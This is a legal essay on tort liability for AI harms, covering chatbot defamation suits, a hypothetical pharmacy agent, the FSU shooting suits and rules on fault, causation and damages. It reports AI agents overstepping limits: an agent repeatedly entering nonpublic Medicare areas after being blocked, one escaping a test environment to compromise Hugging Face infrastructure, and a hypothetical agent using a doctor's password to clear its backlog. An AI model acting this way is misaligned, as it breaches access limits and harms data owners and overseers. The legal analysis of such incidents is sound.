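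In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Walters hadn't proved negligence or actual malice. He also hadn't suffered any loss, as he admitted under oath.

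The ruling on fault matters most here. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's answer that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error no matter how hard it tried to prevent them. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. On actual malice, AEI quotes the judge's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false.

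If other courts applied that last point strictly, a public figure could almost never win a claim about a chatbot's first false answer, because no employee reads the answers before users do. The ruling on negligence leaves later claimants a better chance, because Walters didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. A better-prepared claimant could call an expert to describe safeguards that OpenAI had left out. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much, but worries that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

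A Delaware case against Google shows how a claimant can give a defendant the knowledge that a tort requires. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, says that Google's AI tools first linked him to a white supremacist in 2023. He complained publicly to the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day, but the falsehoods continued. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He is suing over 22 statements made from 14 August onwards, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

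In July 2026 the judge in Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss the case. The judge accepted that when the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove that the people in it who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that letters to its lawyers didn't show what its engineers knew. The judge replied that the legal department might share responsibility for policing the AI's answers, or might have passed the letters on, and that Starbuck was entitled to look for the evidence. The judge distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, and nobody had shown that OpenAI could have known about the false answer.

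The ruling applied a low bar, since Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether the claimant could possibly succeed. The judge gave provisional weight to the AI's statements that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck and that Google had designed it to harm political opponents. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the system's statements habitually false and then rely on them. This is a good objection, and the statements may be worth little as evidence at trial. The letters are much better evidence because people received them.

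Notice is therefore the most practical way to satisfy a knowledge requirement under existing law, but it helps only people who discover a falsehood and complain, so the first harm goes uncompensated. And a company that receives a letter about one invented crime doesn't learn from it that its system will later invent a different one. The judge hadn't seen Starbuck's letters and assumed in his favour that they might have covered the same 22 statements.

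James Keene, whose complaint describes him as a former FBI operative, is making a similar argument in Illinois about AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays with its search results. The summaries allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's in *Google* (2026). A judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements had continued until at least late September, long after he told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

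Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case. Google's AI Overviews allegedly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it, and according to the complaint, none of the web pages Google cited said it had. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024. One later dropped a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false.

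Unlike Walters, Wolf River has readers who believed the statement, and it estimates its losses at between $110 million and $210 million. It also doesn't appear to be a public figure, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out, so negligence may be enough. The main dispute would then be about what care Google should have taken. In the latest reported ruling, from January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling didn't address whether Google defamed anyone.

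A court in Munich has gone further than any of these. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that connected two publishing companies to fraud, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. After the companies sent Google a formal warning, a search on 10 February still returned much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google said it would appeal.

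The German companies obtained an order to stop the false statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so the judges didn't have to determine what anyone at Google knew. This is close to Oliphant's proposal to separate the protection of rights from compensation. Someone who mainly wants a falsehood to stop doesn't have to resolve the problem of machine intent, but Wolf River does because it wants compensation for its lost contracts.

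Ayres and Balkin would mostly keep the ordinary rules of defamation for people who publish what a chatbot told them, because human beings do have intentions. They would treat someone who prompts a chatbot to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true, as acting with actual malice. They would also expect users to make reasonable efforts to verify what they publish.

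### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered nonpublic areas of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* records that the service had repeatedly blocked the agent. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

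A person who kept trying after being refused entry several times would obviously have intended to get in, but here the people involved had apparently asked only for research. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply to such access. A victim seeking compensation would have to consider several torts.

The government agency could sue for trespass to goods, the Australian name for trespass to chattels. Australian courts have sometimes allowed trespass claims over careless acts as well as deliberate ones, which would help the agency. But it would have to persuade a court that electronic entry counts as interference with its computers, and it might have little damage to show. A negligence claim would require it to prove that OpenAI supervised the agent carelessly. If its only loss was the cost of investigating,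 that claim could also fail because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

Patients would have a claim only if the agent had reached information about identifiable people. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue under a statute for serious invasions of privacy without proving damage. This tort fits the wrong better than any other, but the invasion must be intentional or reckless, not just careless. The patients would need evidence that people at OpenAI knew of a substantial risk that the agent would ignore access limits and ran it anyway.

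Later victims may find such evidence more easily. According to Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that another of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like Starbuck's letters, each such incident makes it harder for a developer to say that it was unaware of the risk.

Vicarious liability would give the agency a simpler case. The agent entered the service to finish the research OpenAI's system had been given. A human researcher who did this for an employer would probably still be acting in the course of employment, even if the employer clearly disapproved.

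### The false accusation and the doctor's records

In the pharmacy incident, the customer whom the agent accused of forging prescriptions is better placed than Walters in two ways. A pharmacist who receives a warning from another pharmacy has good reason to believe it, and the accusation caused $50,000 in damage. But the customer must prove malice to overcome California's common-interest protection, and that would be difficult. If no one at the chain saw the message, no one there felt ill will or doubted its truth. The customer's lawyer would therefore look for earlier complaints. If another customer had reported a false accusation a month before and the chain had left the agent running, a jury could find that the staff responsible had recklessly disregarded the truth.

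The doctor must show that the entry into the records system was intentional. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over unauthorised access if they lost at least $5,000. The repairs cost $10,000, but the Act also requires the access to have been intentional. AB 316 would stop the chain from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it wouldn't establish the missing intent, so without one of the newer approaches the doctor is left with a negligence claim.

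| Approach | Customer's reputation, $50,000 | Doctor's records system, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at what the chain's staff intended or knew | Loses if the staff were merely careless | Loses in trespass, but may win in negligence |
| Replace intent and malice with reasonable care | Wins if the chain was careless | Wins if the chain was careless |
| Ascribe intent to the agent and make the chain answer for it | Wins if the court treats the agent as reckless about the truth | Wins even if the chain was careful, provided the entry was part of the agent's job |

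The proviso about the agent's job would probably not protect the chain from liability. Its staff hadn't authorised the agent to use the doctor's password, but they had told it to clear a backlog of prescriptions, and it used the password to do so. Courts often hold employers liable when employees do their assigned work by forbidden means. The chain would have a better argument if the agent had gone through the doctor's records for a purpose unrelated to prescriptions. In that case the doctor would again have to prove that the chain itself had been careless.

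## Proving fault, defect and cause under different torts

Even if the patient in the pharmacy incident can sue for both negligence and a defective product, the patient still has to prove what went wrong. The agent's log records that it changed the dose but not why, and nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Its developer trained the underlying model by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until the output fitted the training data, and no engineer can fully trace one decision back through those settings.

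Lawyers call this the black-box problem, and *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gave an early account of it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. It found that an expert would have serious trouble proving a fault or defect even with the company's documents, training data and logs. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld), many tort scholars have concluded that such proof will usually be infeasible. Whether those scholars are right depends on what each tort requires the claimant to prove.

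### The price of reasonable care

To prove a breach of duty in negligence, the claimant usually names a precaution that the defendant did not take. The best-known test of whether the defendant should have taken it comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

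Suppose the pharmacy chain could have required staff confirmation before its agent took any unusual action, at a cost of $60,000 a year. This step would have cut the annual chance of the incident from 30% to 5%, reducing expected losses by 0.25 × $350,000 = $87,500 a year. That is more than the step costs, so leaving it out was unreasonable, provided the court counts the losses of all four victims.

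The probability in the formula has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of harm. A court that used the full 30% would get $105,000, and might then require a precaution that cost $100,000 but prevented only $87,500 of expected harm.

The formula also limits how much care the law requires. If a second check cost another $40,000 and cut the chance from 5% to 1%, it would prevent only $14,000 of expected losses, and the chain could reasonably omit it. If the incident happened despite the confirmation step, the victims would lose a negligence claim.

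The court can do these sums without knowing why the agent changed the dose. It needs to know how often the agent makes such mistakes and how many of them the staff would catch, and both can be measured from outside the system. This supports Abraham and Sharkey's reply to the sceptics in *Untangling AI Liability*, that reasonable care and defective design are objective standards, which a court can apply without knowing how the system reached its decision. Kenneth Abraham seems to have changed his mind. In 2019 he and Robert Rabin predicted that arguments over engineering failures in automated vehicles would be "needlessly contentious and costly".

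Ramakrishnan adds that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and that they decide whether a driver was careless without any theory of how the driver's brain works. A Jotwell review describes a similar argument in Sharkey's work, that how the system works internally matters much less if the aim is to make the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost pay for it.

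I find this convincing for breach, but someone still has to produce the numbers. The chain may never have measured its agent's error rate, and test results may not hold in a real pharmacy. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that computer vision systems can fail to recognise objects in unfamiliar lighting. Expert witnesses may also be scarce. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists once worked for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to their models.

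The reply is weaker for torts that depend on knowledge. Abraham and Sharkey count defamation among the torts that can avoid the black box problem. That is true when the plaintiff is a private person who only has to prove carelessness, but a senator has to prove actual malice and so must still show what somebody knew.

Sugarman has a different reservation about the Hand formula. He thinks the burden of a precaution is a social judgment and often has no natural price. For example, the confirmation step might make sick people wait longer for their medicine, and the $60,000 doesn't include that delay. Jurors may not do the calculation anyway. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

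### Naming a safer design

The patient's product claim against the model company raises many of the same issues. Under the third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. In states that follow this test, the claimant has to identify the alternative.

CLM, a trade publication for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, explains why defects were easier to prove in older products. If a pressure cooker bursts open, an engineer can examine the locking mechanism. The maker of an AI product may be unable to explain a failure in terms that a jury understands, and according to CLM, this inability is becoming the basis of the claim. It shouldn't be enough by itself, since paracetamol isn't a defective drug just because scientists still don't fully agree on how it relieves pain.

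Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that proving a safer alternative could be unfeasible for a victim. This is a real danger if the alternative is a differently trained model, since the patient can't afford to train one and show that it would not have changed the dose. A safeguard around the model, such as a fixed limit on doses or the confirmation step, is much easier to propose. But the model company can answer that it sells a general-purpose model and that such safeguards were the chain's responsibility, so the design that is easiest for the patient to describe may support a claim against the chain instead of the model company.

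California is kinder to the patient, because its risk-benefit test leaves the company to justify the design.

### When the failure is the evidence

Many states let a jury infer a defect from the failure itself, so that the owner of a new car whose steering locks on its first drive doesn't have to find the broken part. Under this malfunction doctrine, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the claimant must offer evidence that other causes were not solely responsible.

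The second requirement is hard to meet with complicated machines. *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) criticises how courts apply the doctrine to surgical robots and opens with the case of Roland Mracek, a prostate cancer patient in Pennsylvania. During his operation the robot showed error messages and stopped working, so the surgeons finished without it. He sued over the pain and erectile dysfunction that followed. The courts ruled against him without a trial because he had no expert witness and hadn't ruled out other explanations for his injuries. The pharmacy patient would face similar questions about whether someone had mistyped the prescription or the chain had set up the agent badly.

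It is also unclear what counts as a malfunction in an AI system. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) observes that the third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This works well for an airbag. The maker intends it to inflate under certain physical conditions, and if it does that but a passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. AI developers tend to state safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from the developer's intention, however carefully it built the system. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", since a developer becomes strictly liable for failing to achieve a safety goal that it could have avoided setting.

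He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect, taking into account any adequate warning. This removes the tax but gives companies a reason to lower consumers' expectations. Almost every chatbot already warns users that it can make mistakes. The pharmacy patient never saw such a warning and didn't choose the agent, so a court using this test should at least ignore warnings that only the pharmacy chain received.

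### The flour barrel and the operating theatre

Negligence law has its own doctrine for inferring fault from an accident, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The name comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but the court accepted the accident itself as evidence of negligence, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

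American courts use two versions of the rule. The older one requires the thing that caused the injury to have been under the defendant's exclusive control. It suits a barrel in a warehouse but not the pharmacy agent, because one company trained the model and another decided what it could do. The newer one, in the third Restatement, instead requires that such accidents ordinarily happen because a class of people that includes the defendant has been negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is more useful for AI but needs more detail.

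One difficulty with inferring negligence from an accident is that the inference becomes weaker as the industry gets safer. In the pharmacy example, suppose nobody can find out whether the chain used the confirmation step, which is the only precaution that reasonable care requires. Leaving out the step makes an incident six times as likely, however many chains do so. If half of all chains leave it out, they account for 30 of every 35 incidents, or 86%, and an incident is good evidence of negligence. If only one chain in ten leaves it out, careless chains account for just 40% of incidents, so an incident is more likely to have happened at a careful chain.

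Sugarman would retire res ipsa loquitur, because he thinks it conflates two situations. In one, we can infer by common sense that somebody was careless, as with the barrel. In the other, the facts alone don't show carelessness, but the defendants have much better access to the evidence. His example is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from surgery with an injury that one of several medical professionals had almost certainly caused. The patient had been unconscious and couldn't know which. In such cases, Sugarman wants judges to say openly that they are making the defendants prove their innocence, and to explain why.

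Both situations arise with AI. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide resembles the barrel. The pharmacy agent is more like the operating theatre, because the chain and the model company hold the logs and the patient has none. Some lawyers think modern rules on exchanging evidence before trial make it unnecessary to shift the burden of proof, and Ramakrishnan expects most people hurt by an obvious malfunction to find enough evidence eventually. But finding it costs money and reduces the settlement they can expect, so he would let them rely on the malfunction in a negligence claim too.

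Openly shifting the burden of proof to the defendant seems better than relying on res ipsa loquitur, as long as the court specifies what the defendant has to prove. A careful chain can still win if it only has to prove what precautions it took. If it must explain why its agent changed the dose, it will probably lose however careful it was, and liability becomes strict in practice.

### What a developer could have foreseen

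People are not negligent for failing to prevent dangers they could not reasonably have anticipated. Foreseeability also usually decides whether there is proximate cause, meaning a close enough connection between the carelessness and the injury. Abungu (2026) expects companies sued over AI agents to argue that they could not have imagined the outcome.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into three types, which the pharmacy can illustrate.

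| Type of risk | Example | Lior's view of foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure, where the system malfunctions | The agent misreads a prescription | Usually foreseeable |
| Alignment failure, where the system's goals differ from those people gave it | The agent breaks into the doctor's records to clear its backlog | Depends on how generally the court describes the harm |
| Misuse, where a person puts a working system to malicious use | An employee has the agent spread lies about a neighbour | Existing torts should cover it easily |

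Misuse is more complicated than the table shows. The neighbour has a strong claim against the employee, but a claim against the developer is harder because the employee's deliberate wrong came between the developer's conduct and the harm. The court would have to decide whether the risk of such a wrong was part of what made the developer's conduct careless.

Whether an alignment failure was foreseeable depends on how generally it is described. Few people could have predicted that this agent would find this doctor's password, but many could have predicted that an agent under pressure to finish a task might access something without permission. Lior favours the general description because AI companies know about the alignment problem and sell their systems anyway. Otherwise, she argues, they could use the problem to avoid liability altogether.

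But a description can be too general. Everyone can foresee that an AI system might do something harmful, so if that were enough, foreseeability would not limit liability. Sugarman's version of proximate cause is a better guide, because it depends on whether the injury was fairly part of the risk that the defendant took. The confirmation step was meant to stop the agent from acting without permission, so the break-in falls within the risk of leaving that step out. If the doctor tripped over a cable while repairing the records system, that injury probably would not fall within the risk.

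Sugarman admits that courts haven't fully explained their own distinctions. Defendants usually pay when an injury is unexpectedly severe or happens in an unexpected way, but not when it results from an unexpected hazard. He also worries about hindsight, since jurors who know that an agent stole a password may find it hard to imagine not expecting the theft.

Developers have relied less on unpredictability than Abungu's prediction suggests. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Pleading unpredictability would be risky, because a jury might ask why the company released something it couldn't predict. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case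 about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket couldn't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". But the woman lost, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years.

### Whether the missing precaution mattered

Even a careless defendant isn't liable unless the carelessness caused the injury, and the opacity of AI models causes the most trouble here. Suppose a developer failed to test a model properly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that the victim must also show that better testing would have revealed the flaw and led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this can be hard to prove when nobody can trace how the flaw arose.

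The pharmacy patient can at least estimate whether the confirmation step would have prevented the harm. Assuming the step never causes incidents itself, it would have prevented 25 of every 30, so there is an 83% chance that it would have prevented this one. That is well above the "more likely than not" that civil courts require. But a precaution can be worth taking even if it would probably not have prevented a given incident. If a cheaper step cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance of an incident only from 30% to 20%, it would still prevent $35,000 of expected losses. Leaving it out would be negligent, but because it would have prevented only one incident in three, no victim could prove causation in the ordinary way, and the chain could leave it out every year without paying anyone.

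Courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary rule for proving cause. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital mistakenly told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to prove that the overdose had caused the disease, because a normal dose might also have caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. In an earlier case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, a captain didn't turn back for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages even though the sailor might already have drowned.

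These rulings would help people whom the cheaper step would have protected, but they would also make the chain pay in full for every incident, including the two in three that the step wouldn't have prevented. Ramakrishnan defends such leniency by arguing that courts already allow it when they have strong evidence of carelessness, partly because jurors often decide fault and causation in a single verdict.

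An expert can test whether a safeguard would have changed an AI system's output by running the same model on the same prescription many times, with and without the safeguard. Nobody can repeat an operation to see what would have happened if the surgeon had taken more care. The test requires a copy of the model as it was at the time and a record of the input it received. A system that keeps learning may have changed since then, and a developer whose model anyone can download may have no record of how it was used. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason to prefer this riskier kind of release, although a jury could count that choice against them.

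### Differences with and without a reason

Some differences between the torts are justified. People who cause harm deliberately generally have to pay for more remote consequences than people who are merely careless, which makes sense because they are more to blame. Strict liability for manufacturing defects is also justified, since even a careful factory can produce a defective bottle and the buyer can't find out how it happened. That reason seldom applies to AI models, because every copy normally has the same flaw.

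The separate rules for inferring a defect and inferring negligence look more like an accident of history. In *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), a waitress was hurt when a bottle exploded in her hand. Most of the California Supreme Court's judges relied on res ipsa loquitur. Justice Roger Traynor preferred to hold the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence, partly because an injured person can't know what happened in the factory. His approach later grew into strict products liability, which has its own malfunction rule. Both that rule and res ipsa loquitur depend on whether accidents like this usually mean that something was wrong. Yet the pharmacy patient must meet one test against the model company and another against the pharmacy chain for the same wrong dose.

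California's rule that a manufacturer must justify its design makes sense because the manufacturer has the test results and knows what alternatives it considered. Limiting the rule to product claims is harder to defend. The model company has the same information when the patient sues it for negligence, but the patient normally has to prove the whole case.

In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that released a model nobody knew how to make safe. The patient's negligence claim would then be strong because no safer version existed, but the patient might lose the product claim for the same reason in a state that requires proof of a safer alternative design.

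## Losses outside any duty, and dividing the rest among defendants

A claimant who can prove carelessness and causation may still recover nothing, because the duty of care covers only certain harms. The laboratory that lost $90,000 of business while the doctor's records system was down is probably in this position. American courts restrict the duty mainly for financial loss, emotional harm without physical injury, and harm that a third person inflicts.

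### Purely financial loss

In 2015 an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents left the area for months. Local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), mainly because it could find no sensible limit to liability. The businesses proposed to include every firm within five miles, but a restaurant six miles away may have lost customers too, and so may its suppliers. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo had warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" in a 1931 case about accountants.

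Another reason is that businesses can often protect themselves. The laboratory can insure against interruptions, and it knows better than a stranger what a lost day would cost. Its loss may also be larger than the harm to society. If the doctor sends blood samples elsewhere during the outage, a competitor gains some of the business that the laboratory loses.

The fear of endless claims has little force in the pharmacy incident, which involves one laboratory and a known sum. It has much more force when thousands of businesses use a developer's model. If a careless update took the model offline for a day, those businesses and all their customers and suppliers might lose money.

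California makes an exception if the claimant and defendant have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder over delays, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord, because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. The pharmacy's agent was not working for the laboratory's benefit, so this exception probably wouldn't help the laboratory.

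### Emotional harm

Suppose the patient's husband becomes severely depressed after the patient takes the wrong dose. The patient can claim for distress along with the physical injury, but the husband has no physical injury. Courts are cautious about claims for distress alone because distress is harder to verify than a broken bone, some distress is a normal part of life, and one accident can upset many people.

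Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a relative in California can usually recover only if they were closely related to the victim, were at the scene and knew at the time that the event was injuring the victim. The mother in that case recovered nothing because she reached the scene just after a car had hit her son.

These conditions are hard to meet when software causes the injury, because its errors are often invisible. The husband might watch the patient collapse without knowing that the dose was wrong. In *Bird v. Saenz* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by daughters who saw hospital staff rush their mother to surgery but hadn't perceived the medical mistake that injured her. A parent who was in the next room while a chatbot encouraged a child's suicidal plans would face the same obstacle. If the child died, the parent could sue for wrongful death, but in California those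 damages don't cover grief.

Users such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, have a better argument because they are not bystanders. The third Restatement allows claims for serious emotional harm, even without other injury, when the harm arises from an activity in which carelessness is especially likely to cause it. Handling a dead body is a traditional example. Offering a companion chatbot would fit this description much more easily than offering tax preparation software.

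### The shooting at Florida State University

People generally have no duty to control other adults or to warn of the danger they pose. Courts reason that the person who deliberately does harm is most to blame, that others seldom have the power or the right to stop that person, and that a general duty to intervene would have no clear limits. Special relationships create exceptions, such as the landlord's duty to keep criminals out of a building.

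On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of them, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. In *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner discussed his plans with ChatGPT over several months, and that it identified his guns from photographs and explained, shortly before the attack, how to load and fire a shotgun. The shotgun failed to fire, so he used a handgun. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT also advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims.

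Joshi accuses OpenAI both of helping Ikner and of failing to stop him. The rule about third persons is a good defense only against the second accusation. A company that makes an attack easier has done more than fail to prevent it, and Joshi argues that such a company owes bystanders reasonable care in designing its product. She also alleges that OpenAI should have had the system alert a human reviewer, who could have called the police.

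An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company, responding in court to one woman's suit, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

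The obvious comparison is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily identify. Campus police detained the man briefly, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

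In both cases someone allegedly revealed a violent plan in a private conversation. But the therapist had listened to the patient and judged him dangerous, whereas OpenAI says it didn't know about Ikner's plan. The therapist also knew whom to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court that decided *Tarasoff* found no duty to warn the public about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. The FSU suits are in Florida, where an appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

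A duty to report users would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's 100 million users is planning an attack, and a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Even if the filter caught all 100 attackers, it would also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Human review could remove most of the errors, but it would reduce users' privacy. A chatbot can refuse to help someone load a gun outside a university building without reporting them to the police or knowing a victim's name, so Joshi's case is stronger when it focuses on the help ChatGPT gave.

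Florida law gives that argument some support. Florida courts recognise a duty when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Judge Conway used similar reasoning in *Garcia*. However, *Garcia* was about the death of a user, so Joshi needs the court to extend the duty to people a user attacks.

Her claim that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to warn the public is weaker. She bases it partly on the company's stated mission to benefit humanity. A voluntary promise of protection usually creates liability only if someone relied on it or if carrying it out carelessly increased the danger. A general warning that ChatGPT could help a criminal would hardly have kept Chabba away from the campus.

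Others have sued over the same attack. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The complaints in *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* also name Sam Altman. These four suits raise the minimum count of AI tort suits from 62 to 66.

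OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether these claims can proceed.

### When the precaution stops paying for itself

Limits on duty affect how much reason a company has to be careful. The pharmacy chain's confirmation step costs $60,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of an incident from 30% to 5%. On average, it saves the chain a quarter of the damages it would pay for an incident each year.

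| Losses the chain must pay for | Damages per incident | Annual saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $350,000 | $87,500 | $27,500 |
| All except the laboratory's | $260,000 | $65,000 | $5,000 |
| The patient's and the customer's | $250,000 | $62,500 | $2,500 |
| The patient's and the doctor's | $210,000 | $52,500 | −$7,500 |
| The patient's only | $200,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

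The step is worth paying for only if an incident would cost the chain at least $240,000. Once the court excludes the laboratory's loss, that depends on whether the customer can prove malice and so win the defamation claim. The malice requirement, which is meant to let pharmacies warn each other about forged prescriptions, could therefore determine whether the chain has a financial reason to check its agent's actions.

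These figures assume that at most one incident happens each year, that every victim with a valid claim sues and recovers exactly what they lost, and that the chain pays alone and has no insurance. They exclude legal costs, punitive damages and lost customers. Including legal costs or lost customers could make the step worthwhile even in the last row. Insurance could make the step less attractive, unless the insurer charged careful pharmacies less.

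The table also assumes that the chain pays for incidents that happen despite the step. In negligence it wouldn't pay for them, because taking the step would be reasonable care. The step would then remove the whole 30% risk of liability, saving $105,000 if all four losses counted, $78,000 if the laboratory's didn't, and $60,000 if only the patient's did. The step costs $60,000, so in the last case the chain would still gain nothing by taking it.

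Preventing the other three losses is worth $65,000 a year, so the confirmation step would leave society better off even if a competitor gained all of the laboratory's lost business. But a chain that pays only for bodily injury has no financial reason to add the step.

Excluding other people's losses could even hurt the patient. The Hand formula compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents. If a court applying it counted only the patient's injury, $50,000 of prevented harm would not justify a $60,000 precaution. The chain would not have been negligent, so the patient would recover nothing either. A court can avoid this by counting everyone's losses when it decides whether the chain was negligent, even if only some victims can recover.

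### Sharing the loss

Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame on the chain and 40% on the model company. If each pays only its own share, the step saves the chain just $52,500 a year, even when all four victims can recover, so the chain has no financial reason to pay for it. But a jury would probably assign less blame to a chain that had taken the step, which would restore some of the incentive.

Under comparative fault, the claimant's own carelessness also reduces the damages. If the patient noticed that the pills looked wrong but took them anyway, a jury might assign the patient 10% of the blame and reduce the $200,000 to $180,000. California applies this reduction however large the claimant's share is, but most states award nothing once that share reaches about half.

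Dividing the blame is harder when a defendant can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any responsible defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses such as medical bills, but several liability for non-financial losses such as pain.

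Suppose the patient's loss is $120,000 in medical bills and lost wages, plus $80,000 for pain. The patient wasn't careless, and the model company is bankrupt.

| Rule | The chain pays | The patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Several liability | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| California's combination | $168,000 | $32,000 |

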